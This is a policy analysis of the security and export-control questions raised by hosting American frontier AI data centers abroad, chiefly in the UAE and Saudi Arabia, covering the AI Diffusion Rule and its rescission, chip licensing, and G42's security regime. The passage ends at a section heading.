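Localization rules, which restrict sending data abroad, are often the main reason for local hosting. Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’* cites both these rules and network delay as reasons Amazon, Microsoft and Google have data centers abroad. The UAE's 2019 law on health data, for example, generally bars companies from storing or processing patients' records abroad, with some exceptions. A hospital bound by such a rule needs a model that runs in the country, even if it has a fast connection to models elsewhere.

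If a law only requires companies to store data locally, the developer can keep the records in the host country and still run the model in Texas. A law that restricts processing data outside the host country usually doesn't specify which model to use. If last year's model is good enough for a hospital that wants summaries of doctors' notes, the developer can obey the law without sending its newest weights there.

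The main reasons to build such large AI data centers in the Gulf are electricity, money and diplomacy, rather than faster responses or local data laws. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that data centers there neither shorten the delay for users in Asia and Oceania nor satisfy other countries' data rules. The Saudi state-backed company Humain is planning infrastructure with the American companies AMD and Cisco to serve customers around the world, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI thaw*. Much of that work could run elsewhere, and American policymakers disagree about how much risk the benefits of running it in the Gulf justify.

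### The case for hosting abroad

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but on 20 November 2026 he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said China would otherwise take all the data centers, but he gave no details of the tax and admitted he hadn't yet told his own officials. A blanket tax would treat a Finnish site that runs an old chatbot the same as a Gulf site that trains an unreleased model. Brookings asks the more useful question of which workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions, but its August 2026 paper, partly funded by Google's charity Google.org, leaves most of the answer to later papers.

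Advocates of hosting abroad cite the shortage of power in the United States, where a new power source took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Voters also supported limits on data centers in 53 of 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to Ballotpedia figures in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). The power argument applies best to training, but training also exposes the most to theft.

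The other main argument is about customers and allies. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, argues that the country that leads in deploying computing worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use. If American companies stay away, Chinese companies may take their place. After the United States restricted chip sales to the Gulf in late 2023, Chinese companies offered governments there AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. IFP, another think tank, argues that cloud services run by American companies are more secure than sales of hardware alone and keep customers for longer.

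Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposes using access to American chips to win concessions from the UAE and Saudi Arabia, such as limiting their investments in Chinese AI or replacing Chinese cloud services. The Emirati government platform TAMM relied on Tencent's cloud when the article appeared.

These are good arguments for selling American computing abroad but weaker ones for sending the newest weights. A ministry could leave Tencent for an American cloud that runs a nine-month-old model. The customer argument does favor newer models when a Chinese competitor offers one that is almost as good.

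### The case against

In a late 2024 survey of the debate, based on dozens of interviews, the Carnegie Endowment called the critics' position a strategy of control. Its supporters would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of close allies and exclude countries such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India. They fear that a host could steal weights, or seize a data center if it thought a major breakthrough was near, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also think that Chinese spies can work more easily in the Gulf and that its programs against insider threats lag far behind those of Western allies. Some add that exporting weights and large clusters would bring more countries into the race to build advanced AI, leaving less time for safety testing.

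A host country could also gain leverage without stealing anything. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing would probably be enough to cause real harm if a host could credibly threaten to switch it off. Brookings compares this risk to American dependence on chip factories in Taiwan, but considers a similar degree of concentration unlikely. It also warns that the United States might have to promise to defend the sites.

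But the Gulf depends on the United States too. Its AI chips and much of the software running on them are American, as EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much* (2026) points out. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models worldwide, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026). That gives partners a reason to want models that Washington can't switch off. Trump's tax threat could also speed up the Gulf's own AI development, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). Keeping American AI at home protects the weights but could push partners toward China.

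### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations about how soon AI will change the balance of power between states. Supporters of control often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, which would make even a short lead worth protecting at great commercial cost. Opponents often expect AI to spread gradually over decades, as electricity did, and think a country would gain more from using it widely than from having it first. The hacking abilities of recent models support the first view in cybersecurity, but they are weak evidence about how quickly whole economies will change.

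The two sides also disagree about whether China can replace American suppliers. In remarks leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. If he is right, China can't soon equip a Gulf campus on the scale of Stargate UAE, and Washington can demand strict security terms without losing the deal. But China could still supply smaller sites that only run already trained models, and a Gulf company can run China's free models on the American chips it already has.

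Another open question is whether the United States can build enough at home. On 19 November the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, but it still needed the House's approval. The Gulf's capacity is limited too. The UAE-US AI Campus, running at its full 5 gigawatts all year, would use:

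5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 43,800 gigawatt-hours, or about 44 terawatt-hours

The Gulf countries together produced just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States, so the campus would use more than 5 percent of the Gulf's output. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore want American companies to spread their data centers among democratic allies such as Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries. American police would still have no authority at those sites, but the host countries have closer security ties to the United States.

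There is little evidence about how far the United States can trust a Gulf host. G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese companies in 2024, but Lawfare reports that they passed to an investment company that, like G42, is controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. But Gulf governments hope that becoming essential to American AI companies will persuade Washington to defend them, according to Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*. A government caught stealing weights would risk losing that protection as well as its chip supply. This risk would deter theft less if the government stopped expecting the United States to defend it.

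## US export controls on weights and on the chips that run them

The US government cannot police data centers in Abu Dhabi, but those data centers need American chips, and it controls which chips may leave the United States. A company that needs an export license tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who will receive the item, where and for what purpose. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and can approve the shipment on conditions, such as requiring the recipient to guard the building in a specified way, keep certain people out or open its records. If the recipient breaks the conditions, BIS can refuse the next shipment.

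The US can attach export conditions to chips or to weights. Conditions on chips give the government influence over a site before anyone installs a model there, but it loses much of that influence once the chips arrive. Conditions on weights apply even if the model runs on chips that have been in the country for years. In January 2025, BIS tried to impose both kinds of conditions.

### The first export control on weights

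BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS wanted companies to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security conditions, and to build large training clusters in places with a low risk of diversion, in which chips or models reach someone the United States wants to keep them from.

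The export rules give each type of controlled item a code. For weights, BIS created the code 4E091, which covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. An operation is a single multiplication or addition. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in a long training run:

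10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

Leading developers now have larger clusters than that, so their best models would easily exceed the threshold. Models with published weights were exempt, because anyone can download them.

The number of training operations is fairly easy to check, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a theft would be. A small model trained on a larger model's answers could fall far below the threshold and still be worth stealing.

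BIS required a license to send 4E091 weights to anyone in a foreign country, including allies. It argued that exporting advanced models increases the risk of theft even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls. It also required a license for advanced chips worldwide, partly because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy them in countries without controls.

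A developer might have tried to avoid the control by training its model abroad, so that the weights were never exported from the United States. BIS therefore added a foreign direct product rule, which extended the control to some weights produced in other countries on chips made with American technology.

Many companies would not have needed to apply for a license. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization covered companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The list excluded the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

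### Limits on storage and training

A company that planned many foreign data centers could apply to become a validated end user, which let it receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Companies from the allied group could get a universal authorization, valid in many countries, while others could get a national authorization for a single country. In return, they accepted the terms in Supplement No. 10, including the conditions on data rates, guards and staff vetting.

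| Activity with a 4E091 model | Terms for a validated end user |
|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Allowed in allied countries. Elsewhere, the site also had to meet the security conditions, and a company from the allied group had to own or operate it. Never allowed in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo |
| Training | Allowed only in allied countries, and not on computing rented to a company from outside the group |
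| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | Allowed if it used no more than 25 percent of the operations in the original training |
| Answering customers' questions | Allowed |

The storage terms would have barred storing these weights at a site that G42 both owned and ran. But BIS wrote "owned or operated", so a site with an American owner could have qualified even if a local company ran the building and controlled the door logs.

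The limits on training made sense because training exposes the most to theft, but the fine-tuning allowance was generous. A developer that had trained a model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations could have used another 10²⁶ to fine-tune it in the Gulf, which was enough training to bring a new model under the control. The site would have held the full weights throughout the fine-tuning.

Companies also had to report to BIS twice a year how many advanced chips they had at each site. Those with a universal authorization had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. All the companies had to keep records for five years, cooperate with BIS audits, stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and report most Chinese ownership stakes.

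The ownership checks had the same gap as the vetting of staff. BIS looked for influence by China and other embargoed countries, so a company controlled by its own host government could have passed.

### Caps on computing abroad

A company with a universal authorization also had to limit the share of its AI computing located in certain places. BIS included the chips of the company's parents and subsidiaries when it calculated that share.

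| Where the computing is | American company | Company from another allied country |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | At most 50 percent | No cap |
| Outside the allied group | At most 25 percent | At most 25 percent |
| In any one country outside the allied group | At most 7 percent | At most 7 percent |

An American company with a million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 outside the allied group, but no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries, such as the UAE. To place all 250,000, it would have needed sites in at least four of them.

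The caps would have done little to prevent theft. Eight Nvidia B200 chips have enough memory for a model of one terabyte, so the 70,000 chips in the UAE could hold:

70,000 ÷ 8 = 8,750 copies

Because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, the caps were less useful for preventing theft than for keeping the largest training clusters close to home and preventing any one host country from gaining much leverage over an American company. They might have increased the number of places to guard, since a company that reached the 7 percent cap in one country would have had to build in another.

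### The objection from allies and industry

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule and until 15 January 2026 to meet the site security conditions. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime.

Allies and American AI companies had complained that the rule could weaken competitiveness and slow innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Nvidia was one of the loudest critics. BIS, now under the Trump administration, agreed with the critics. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". BIS also said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according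 to Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks.

Much of this criticism was fair. Poland and Germany are both in the EU single market and NATO, but a Polish company would have faced limits that a German one would not. The security conditions were also broad. BIS required controls equivalent to FedRAMP High at a validated end user's data centers, even at a site that held no frontier weights and was used only to run a film recommendation system.

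In the original text, BIS had answered some of the objections. It acknowledged that American developers might need large clusters abroad and might have to store models there to serve foreign customers well. It had also created exceptions for trusted companies and delayed the deadlines to give companies time to prepare and comment. Its main reply was that spies can also steal weights in a friendly country.

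That reply justifies controls on weights better than controls on chips. The chip license requirement affected buyers and sellers worldwide, while only a few developers can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Those developers need strong security at their foreign sites anyway. BIS could have dropped the country groups and the caps and kept the conditions for storing weights, but it abandoned the whole rule.

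### Eighteen months without enforcement

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, although BIS did not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to decide whether the press release itself counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations.

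A replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule seemed close on 26 February 2026, when BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of it. In its published plan, BIS promised a simpler framework for the "secure deployment" of American AI abroad. BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

The half-finished repeal also raised doubts about older controls. On 31 May, BIS had to clarify that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a license for advanced chips under a 2023 requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

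On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule in a Federal Register document, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, lists what BIS removed, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies two provisions that it kept.

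| Part of the AI Diffusion Rule | Status since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 4E091, the control on weights | Removed |
| Extension to weights produced abroad | Removed |
| Exception for companies from the allied group | Removed |
| Validated end-user authorization for data centers, which carried the caps and site conditions | Removed |
| Worldwide license requirement for advanced chips | Replaced by narrower controls |
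| Exception for chip manufacturing | Kept |
| Worldwide reach of the control on foreign-made advanced chips | Kept |

No export control written specifically for model weights remains in force. The site conditions no longer bind anyone either, because they applied through the authorization that BIS removed. An earlier version of that authorization, which BIS created in 2024, had its own security conditions, but Holland & Knight lists the whole authorization as removed, so the 2024 conditions don't apply. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

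Closed weights are still subject to the general export rules, like most American technology. A developer usually needs a license to send them to Iran or to a company on BIS's main blacklist. It normally doesn't need one to load its newest model onto a server in Abu Dhabi, and BIS doesn't tell it how to protect the copy.

Prosecutors probably also lost a useful charge when the rule was repealed. Under 4E091, a technician who knowingly sent stolen weights from Abu Dhabi to Beijing without a license could have violated the export rules. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that he meant to help a foreign government. Part of the case against the Google engineer Linwei Ding failed on that point.

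### Security conditions in chip licenses

BIS can still require security measures at a foreign site when it licenses chips for that site. Companies now need a license to ship advanced chips to about 45 countries, regardless of who will use them, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A July 2026 rule exempts shipments to the UAE if BIS has approved the recipient and all the users in advance.

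BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews applications to sell certain chips to China. Among other things, the recipient must show BIS that it has sufficient security procedures. BIS could ask a buyer in Saudi Arabia for something similar and add terms about weights, such as a ban on loading a frontier model onto the chips until an outside assessor has approved the site.

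Such a condition binds the company that accepts the license. If that company is a local operator, it would have to pass the condition on to the American developer that rents the servers. BIS could require this too, but it would have to include the requirement when writing the license. The 2018 export law generally keeps license applications and their terms confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often BIS includes such conditions.

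The biggest gap is that many American companies can get advanced chips abroad without a license. In November 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where these chips require one, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. But it exempted shipments to companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the supplier reports them every month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia without a license, so BIS can't use license conditions to require security there. The exemption makes sense for preventing diversion, because American companies are less likely to pass chips to China, but they are also the most likely to bring frontier weights to these countries.

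### A rule about customers

Most of the November 2026 rule concerns who uses foreign data centers. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips could rent them in third countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to stop them from renting large numbers. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

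The new section 744.24 of the export rules requires a license for chips when the supplier knows that a data center will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of computing power. A B200 chip has about 36,000 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 chips

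Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several connected sites, because BIS counts those sites together. The control also applies after delivery. If a site in Malaysia starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the change of use requires a license, as National Law Review explains. Sites that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

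Suppliers have to find out who a data center's customers are, and whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data center won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. This gives operators a strong reason to keep good customer records. Those records could also help an American developer that wants to know who else uses the site, but the developer would have to get them through its contract.

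But the rule doesn't require anyone to guard weights, and it does little to reduce the risk from other tenants in the same building. A Chinese company can rent a few racks there for its own ordinary servers, and section 744.24 would not apply because those servers don't use controlled chips.

The threshold also does not stop a Chinese company from running a stolen model on rented chips. If each copy of a one-terabyte model needs eight B200s, 333 chips could run 41 copies, which is too few to serve millions of customers but plenty for a hacking team.

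### BIS's authority and the bill in Congress

BIS may also lack the legal authority for some of this. The agency used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed a change in the law. The bill would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to American technology through the cloud.

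The Remote Access Security Act had some bipartisan support but had not become law by mid-November 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters will have to introduce it again. The act would give the controls on rented computing a stronger legal basis, but it would not by itself restore the control on weights or set security standards for the sites that hold them.

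### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The government can also restrict a model without issuing a general rule. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. Anthropic disabled both worldwide, and the Atlantic Council attributed the shutdown to US export controls. The government published no new rule and held no public comment period.

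Several parts of the export rules let BIS inform an individual company that it needs a license for a particular item, customer or destination. BIS added another such provision in November 2026, for chips that might serve Chinese companies through foreign data centers. BIS could send a developer a similar notice about weights, requiring a license before the developer sends an unreleased model to a certain country. It could then approve the transfer on conditions tailored to the model and the building where the weights would be kept, and it could act within days if it learned of a new threat.

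A letter has serious disadvantages as a security policy. It binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor could keep the same kind of model at a less secure site. BIS also has to know about the developer's plans before the weights leave, and developers have had no general duty to apply for permission since the end of 4E091. The public may never see the letter's terms. A letter can also disrupt service for customers who had nothing to do with the government's concern, as happened with Anthropic's worldwide shutdown.

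### How much security chips can buy

Export controls give the US government the most leverage while a host is still waiting for chips. The first 200 megawatts at the UAE-US AI Campus are 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts, so the Emirates have a lot to lose if shipments stop. A host that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to comply because those chips will keep working after a dispute, although it will eventually need replacements and newer models. The leverage is also weaker at smaller sites because Chinese suppliers could equip them instead.

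The US government also has to find out whether the recipient complies. End-use checks require the host country's consent, and a private assessor needs a visa, so the host can obstruct both just by delaying the paperwork. Withholding chips in response works only if the host still wants them and American officials are willing to interrupt a valuable deal.

Four months after publishing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. A large data center takes much longer than that to build, so companies are unlikely to spend heavily on thicker walls or separate server rooms to meet conditions that may be dropped before the building opens. A developer can write the same requirements into its lease, where they remain binding if BIS changes its policy.

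An export license binds the company that holds it, not the host government. If Emirati officials seized a server, the operator might lose its license, but the government would not have broken any commitment under it. BIS addressed part of this problem in 2025 by allowing a company from outside the allied group to get a national authorization only after its government reached an arrangement with the United States. The company could lose its authorization if either government ended the arrangement.

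## The security terms for American AI in the United Arab Emirates

The best-documented attempt to protect American AI by agreement is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Since 2024, American companies and officials have traded investment and chips for security promises from G42, the Emirati company building Stargate UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42 and is also the country's national security adviser, so if the Emirati state wanted a model's weights, the company guarding the building would answer to one of the state's most senior security officials.

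### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft (2024) announced that an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern their work on security, trade rules and responsible AI. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which consulted the US and UAE governments while drafting it. It requires each company to give security assurances to its own government. In May 2024 the two governments had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), which carried a Reuters interview with Smith.

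If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries, so it doesn't depend on Emirati courts. G42 has computing sites in France and four American states that Microsoft could seize. But Microsoft would first have to discover the theft, then act against a company it partly owns. An agreement between two companies also can't keep Emirati police out of a building, the way Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia keeps out Luxembourg's police.

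Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the deal could include exporting model weights. He thought encryption for weights in use was at least a year away, so Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data center with its own limits on who could enter. The companies didn't publish their safeguards. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing.

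Smith later said Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. To run those models on those chips, Microsoft must have loaded their weights there. It isn't publicly known which models these are, or whether Microsoft built the vault.

### The first license and a visit to the data center

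In July 2024 the House China Select Committee asked for an official intelligence assessment of the deal and wanted the government to wait for it. The Commerce Department approved a license for Microsoft to ship advanced chips to the UAE in September. Unnamed sources described some of its conditions in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). Microsoft had to keep several groups out of the facility:

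- people from China and other countries under a US arms embargo
- anyone working for the Chinese government or an organization headquartered in China
- anyone on BIS's main blacklist or under Treasury sanctions

Microsoft also couldn't let people from the embargoed countries train models there. These conditions mainly prevent China from using the chips. Keeping Chinese staff out also protects weights from one group of possible thieves, but the sources mentioned no ban on people who work for Emirati intelligence and no rule about storing or copying weights.

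In October 2024 a group of American researchers visited the UAE and toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. Four of them described the trip in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Emirati government paid the travel costs of some members of the group, but it didn't fund the research or have input into the text before publication.

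G42 and Microsoft told the visitors that the site's security matched ordinary US commercial standards. The visitors found this plausible and saw nothing to contradict it, but they couldn't verify it. They doubted that these standards are enough, because commercial data centers mostly prepare for privacy breaches and cybercrime, not for a full attack by a state. They made the same criticism of data centers in the United States.

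G42 also gave CSIS documents listing its controls. It had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security measures. That number is hard to interpret without knowing which controls G42 chose and how well it carries them out. FedRAMP High, the standard BIS wanted for foreign sites in its 2025 rule, draws about 400 controls from the same catalog.

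According to a Semafor report cited by CSIS, US Defense Department contractors audited the Microsoft-operated sites for weaknesses China could exploit. This is the most reassuring public evidence, because the auditors were outsiders who know how states attack. But nobody has published the results, and the reported audits looked for Chinese spies rather than theft by the host.

### From the campus deal to the first chips

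When President Trump announced the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of US technology". According to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*, he also wrote that Washington would authorize advanced data centers only if they worked with approved American operators and cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI. The two governments now had a framework for AI cooperation, but they don't seem to have published detailed security terms.

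G42 waited several months for chips of its own. In October 2025, after reports that the administration had left it out of a deal to export Nvidia chips, G42 insisted that it could safely house and own them, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). On 19 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor their compliance.

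The department didn't list those requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which supports the sales, urges the department to publish them so that chip makers and data center operators know which rules to plan for. Publishing them would also help AI developers, who need to know whether the requirements cover copies of their models or only the chips when deciding whether to rent servers from G42.

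### What the Regulated Technology Environment contains

The day after the November approval, G42 (2025) announced that its own security regime, the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), would govern the new chips and had been "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The department's statement doesn't mention the RTE. It describes BIS as engaging with the companies about the requirements, which suggests that some details were still open.

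Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, traces the RTE to the assurance agreement with Microsoft. He told an American security conference in July 2026 that both Microsoft and the US government had heavily influenced its design, according to The National. G42 has published a short list of its parts:

| Part of the RTE | What it could protect | Who is known to check it | What is public |
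|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access controls | Chips and weights | BIS can check on the chips, if the UAE allows it | That entry is restricted |
| Logical access controls (who can log in) | Weights and computing time | Microsoft has audit rights over G42's use of its technology | That logins are restricted |
| Staff screening | Chips and weights | G42 names no auditor | That screening takes place, but not whom it excludes |
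| Monitoring and logging | Computing time, and weights if the logs include data transfers | G42 names no auditor | That it is continuous |
| Segregation | Chips and weights | G42 names no auditor | That it keeps use "controlled and compliant" |

The Next Web is the source for the audit rights in the second row. BIS also promised to monitor compliance with the November 2025 approvals, though it hasn't said how.

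Locked doors and guards do more than any other part of the RTE to keep chips from leaving the country. They also keep strangers away from servers that hold weights. They don't protect the chips or the weights from the Emirati state, because a company chaired by the national security adviser would be unlikely to turn away the state's officers.

Restrictions on logins matter more for protecting weights, because someone with an administrator's password may be able to copy a model without physical access to the servers. How well these restrictions work depends on who controls the accounts. If an American developer controls them and keeps the encryption keys in the United States, G42's staff can maintain the servers without being able to read the model. If Core42 controls them, the developer has to trust Core42 to protect the model. G42 hasn't said which arrangement it uses for outside developers.

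Core42 does use encryption to protect customers from foreign governments. According to CSIS, the company's software runs on top of Microsoft's confidential computing and encrypts customers' data in the UAE, so the US government could obtain the files with a court order but not read them. This is attractive to an Emirati hospital, but it could also keep the FBI from reading evidence that a thief stored with Core42.

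G42's staff screening probably follows the terms of its export licenses. If so, it has the same gap as BIS's 2025 vetting rules, which focused on China rather than the host country's intelligence service.

Logs can reveal a theft only if they record the right activity and someone outside the company reads them. A list of users and the hours they worked would show whether a Chinese company had rented the chips, but detecting the theft of weights requires records of large file transfers, new drives and traffic on the management network. Ideally, these records would be copied to the United States as they are made.

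Segregation probably protects weights the most if it gives each developer locked rooms and separate networks, like Smith's vault. But G42 could mean something much weaker, such as keeping American chips apart from its other equipment. That would make the chips easier to count but wouldn't separate one developer's model from another company's staff. G42's published list also doesn't include limits on outgoing data, or a way to erase weights in an emergency such as the Iranian strikes of March 2026.

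### Continuous proof of where the chips are

In February 2026 G42 announced plans for an "assurance framework" to supplement the RTE. The framework would continuously show where each American chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorized. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the framework was a voluntary pilot (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*). He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly.

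G42 wrote only that it intended to build this system. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, describes the system in the present tense, as if it already tracked every workload. There seems to be no independent confirmation that it is running.

G42 hasn't explained how it would verify a chip's location. One known method is to send the chip a random number, have it sign the number with its secret key, and time the reply. Since signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most this far from the server that asked:

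200,000 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 100 kilometers

With a trusted server in Abu Dhabi, the method could show that a chip hasn't gone to China. Like an end-use check, it wouldn't detect the theft of weights.

The second part of the plan is to track how the chips are used, down to individual tokens. This could expose an unauthorized customer, or an employee who secretly runs a developer's model on G42's machines. But it can't detect a thief who has moved the weights to other computers and runs the model there.

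Token records could help with theft if the developer compared them with the data leaving the building. Suppose the token records account for 4 megabytes of answers a second, but 5 megabytes are leaving. The unexplained megabyte a second would be enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

A daily comparison would catch that early, so a system for tracking chips would also give weights some protection. G42 hasn't proposed this, and the comparison would require accurate records of all the site's other traffic.

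### The rule of July 2026

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licenses for most of the important chip buyers in the UAE. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, effective from 10 July, moved the country into the same export category as close US allies. BIS praised the UAE's export controls and its help in the war with Iran, and noted that it keeps an export control officer there. The move alone didn't free advanced AI chips from licensing. For those, the final recipient and all the users have to be on a list of approved entities:

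| Recipient in the UAE | License for advanced AI chips | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Not needed | 6 April 2027, unless BIS extends their status |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | Needed, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | Not applicable |
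| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Needed, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

BIS attached no security conditions for data centers to the list. To join, a company asks BIS for an opinion, and the commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decides within 30 days. BIS considers the applicant's compliance record, but Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't specify what information the applicant has to provide.

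The first row of the table has received less attention than G42's status, but it matters for weight security. A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and the Emirati armed forces can now import the most advanced ones without applying for a license. This doesn't mean they intend to steal anything, but it removes a step at which American officials could have asked what the chips were for.

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies". If they don't, they have to apply to keep their status. BIS didn't define the phrase, and export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a requirement. The phrase could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to American investors, or placing the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate American-controlled board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks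 about selling a majority stake.

These three options would affect the security of weights differently. Registering a parent company in Delaware would bring it under the Economic Espionage Act's rules on conduct abroad and make it easier for American courts to order it to produce records. Registration probably wouldn't have either effect on an Emirati subsidiary or its technicians. A separate board would help more if it controlled the guards, the logs and the management network. Emirati police could still enter the building under all three options.

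G42 also has a commercial reason to resist becoming an American company. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want computing outside the reach of American law. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American "would fatally compromise" that pitch. The change would give American investigators more power, but it would also drive away some of G42's customers.

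### Can the United States trust G42?

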